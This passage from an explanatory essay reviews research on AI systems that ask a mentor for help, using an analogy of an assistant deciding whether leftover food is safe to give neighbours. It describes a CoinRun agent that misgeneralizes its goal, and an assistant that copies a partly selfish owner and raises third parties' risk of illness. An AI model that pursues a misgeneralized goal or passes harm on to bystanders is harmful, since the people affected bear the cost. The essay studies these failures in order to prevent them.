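The guarantee also depends on how the machine describes situations. If the assistant records only how long food has been out, it will treat a peanut curry as familiar after asking about a plain one, even if a neighbour is allergic to peanuts. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar problem with X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually mean a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description would have to treat the two as very different. Plaut and colleagues point out that the machine doesn't need the full description, only a way to measure how unfamiliar a situation is. But to measure this reliably, it has to notice the differences that matter, which may require already knowing something about the danger. According to the follow-up, detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly remains a major open problem.

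An AI system that can ask for help may still ask too late. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. In the usual version of this test, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the agent learns to run to the end and misses the coin when it is somewhere else. The agent consistently performed better when it could ask for help, but with methods that relied on its internal state, it asked only after making a mistake. The researchers found signs that this internal state didn't represent the coin, in which case a coin in a new place wouldn't look unfamiliar to the agent. Asking after a mistake may be acceptable in a game, but not when the first mistake cannot be undone.

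Xie and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated agents to recognise and avoid situations they couldn't get out of, and to call for a person if they got stuck. The agents learned faster and needed less human help than those using earlier methods. But this approach relies on a person being able to rescue the agent, which isn't possible after a fatal crash. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, built a benchmark for deciding when to hand over control to an expert. The agents can't practise with the expert during training, so they must work out when to ask in conditions they haven't seen before.

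### A mentor who doesn't bear the harm

So far the owner has been careful with the neighbours' health. Suppose instead that taking food to the bin costs the owner 1 point of effort and a serious illness costs the neighbours 100, and ignore the value of the meal. Each hour past four then adds 1 point of expected harm. An owner with altruism coefficient α gives food away until the harm, weighted by α, equals the effort, weighted by 1 − α. This happens at

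4 + (1 − α)/α hours

The table assumes that leftovers are equally likely to have been out for any time up to ten hours. (This example and its calculations are not from the papers.)

| Owner's α | Gives food away after up to | Chance of a serious illness in 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | 0% |
| 0.5 | 5 hours | 5% |
| 0.2 | 8 hours | 55% |
| 0 | 10 hours | 84% |

An assistant that copied its owner perfectly would have no regret in any of these cases, because regret is measured only against the owner. A completely selfish owner is also very easy to copy, because the owner gives away everything. The assistant therefore never makes a mistake, and the distance check leads to at most 20 questions. The guarantee holds in full even though the neighbours have an 84% chance of a serious illness.

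Local generalisation fails to protect the neighbours when the owner is partly selfish. An owner with an α of 0.2 bins food just after eight hours, when giving it away would carry a 4% risk. If the assistant gives it away because the owner approved food that was a minute fresher, it adds the whole 4% to the neighbours' risk, however similar the two cases are. The assistant may therefore be more dangerous than the owner it learned from. By the owner's weights, the mistake hardly matters, because the owner is almost indifferent at that point.

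Better learning wouldn't solve either problem, because the assistant sees only the owner's choices and would behave the same way however many people fell ill. The owner protects other people only as far as the owner cares about them, as in the off-switch example where an action harms third parties. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use AI for them. They allow the mentor to be imperfect, but measure success against whatever the mentor does. They also cite Vanessa Kosoy's 2019 result that a machine can learn to do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result doesn't apply to the selfish owner, who doesn't take only safe actions.

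The designer could choose a neighbour as the mentor instead. Even a selfish neighbour would be a better choice here, because neighbours risk the illness and don't have to carry anything to the bin. The designer could also let the machine disagree with its mentor. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies systems that learn to correct an expert's answers. But the food assistant would need evidence from another source that the owner's choices were dangerous, and that evidence would come too late if a neighbour had to be hospitalised first.

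*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor, partly because a capable one can be expensive or impractical at scale. The machine can follow a given policy or do nothing, and it experiments only when it can be sure that an error wouldn't be catastrophic. A food assistant designed this way would throw away anything too unfamiliar, regardless of whether its owner cared about the neighbours. This approach works only if doing nothing is safe, which may not be true for a car in moving traffic.
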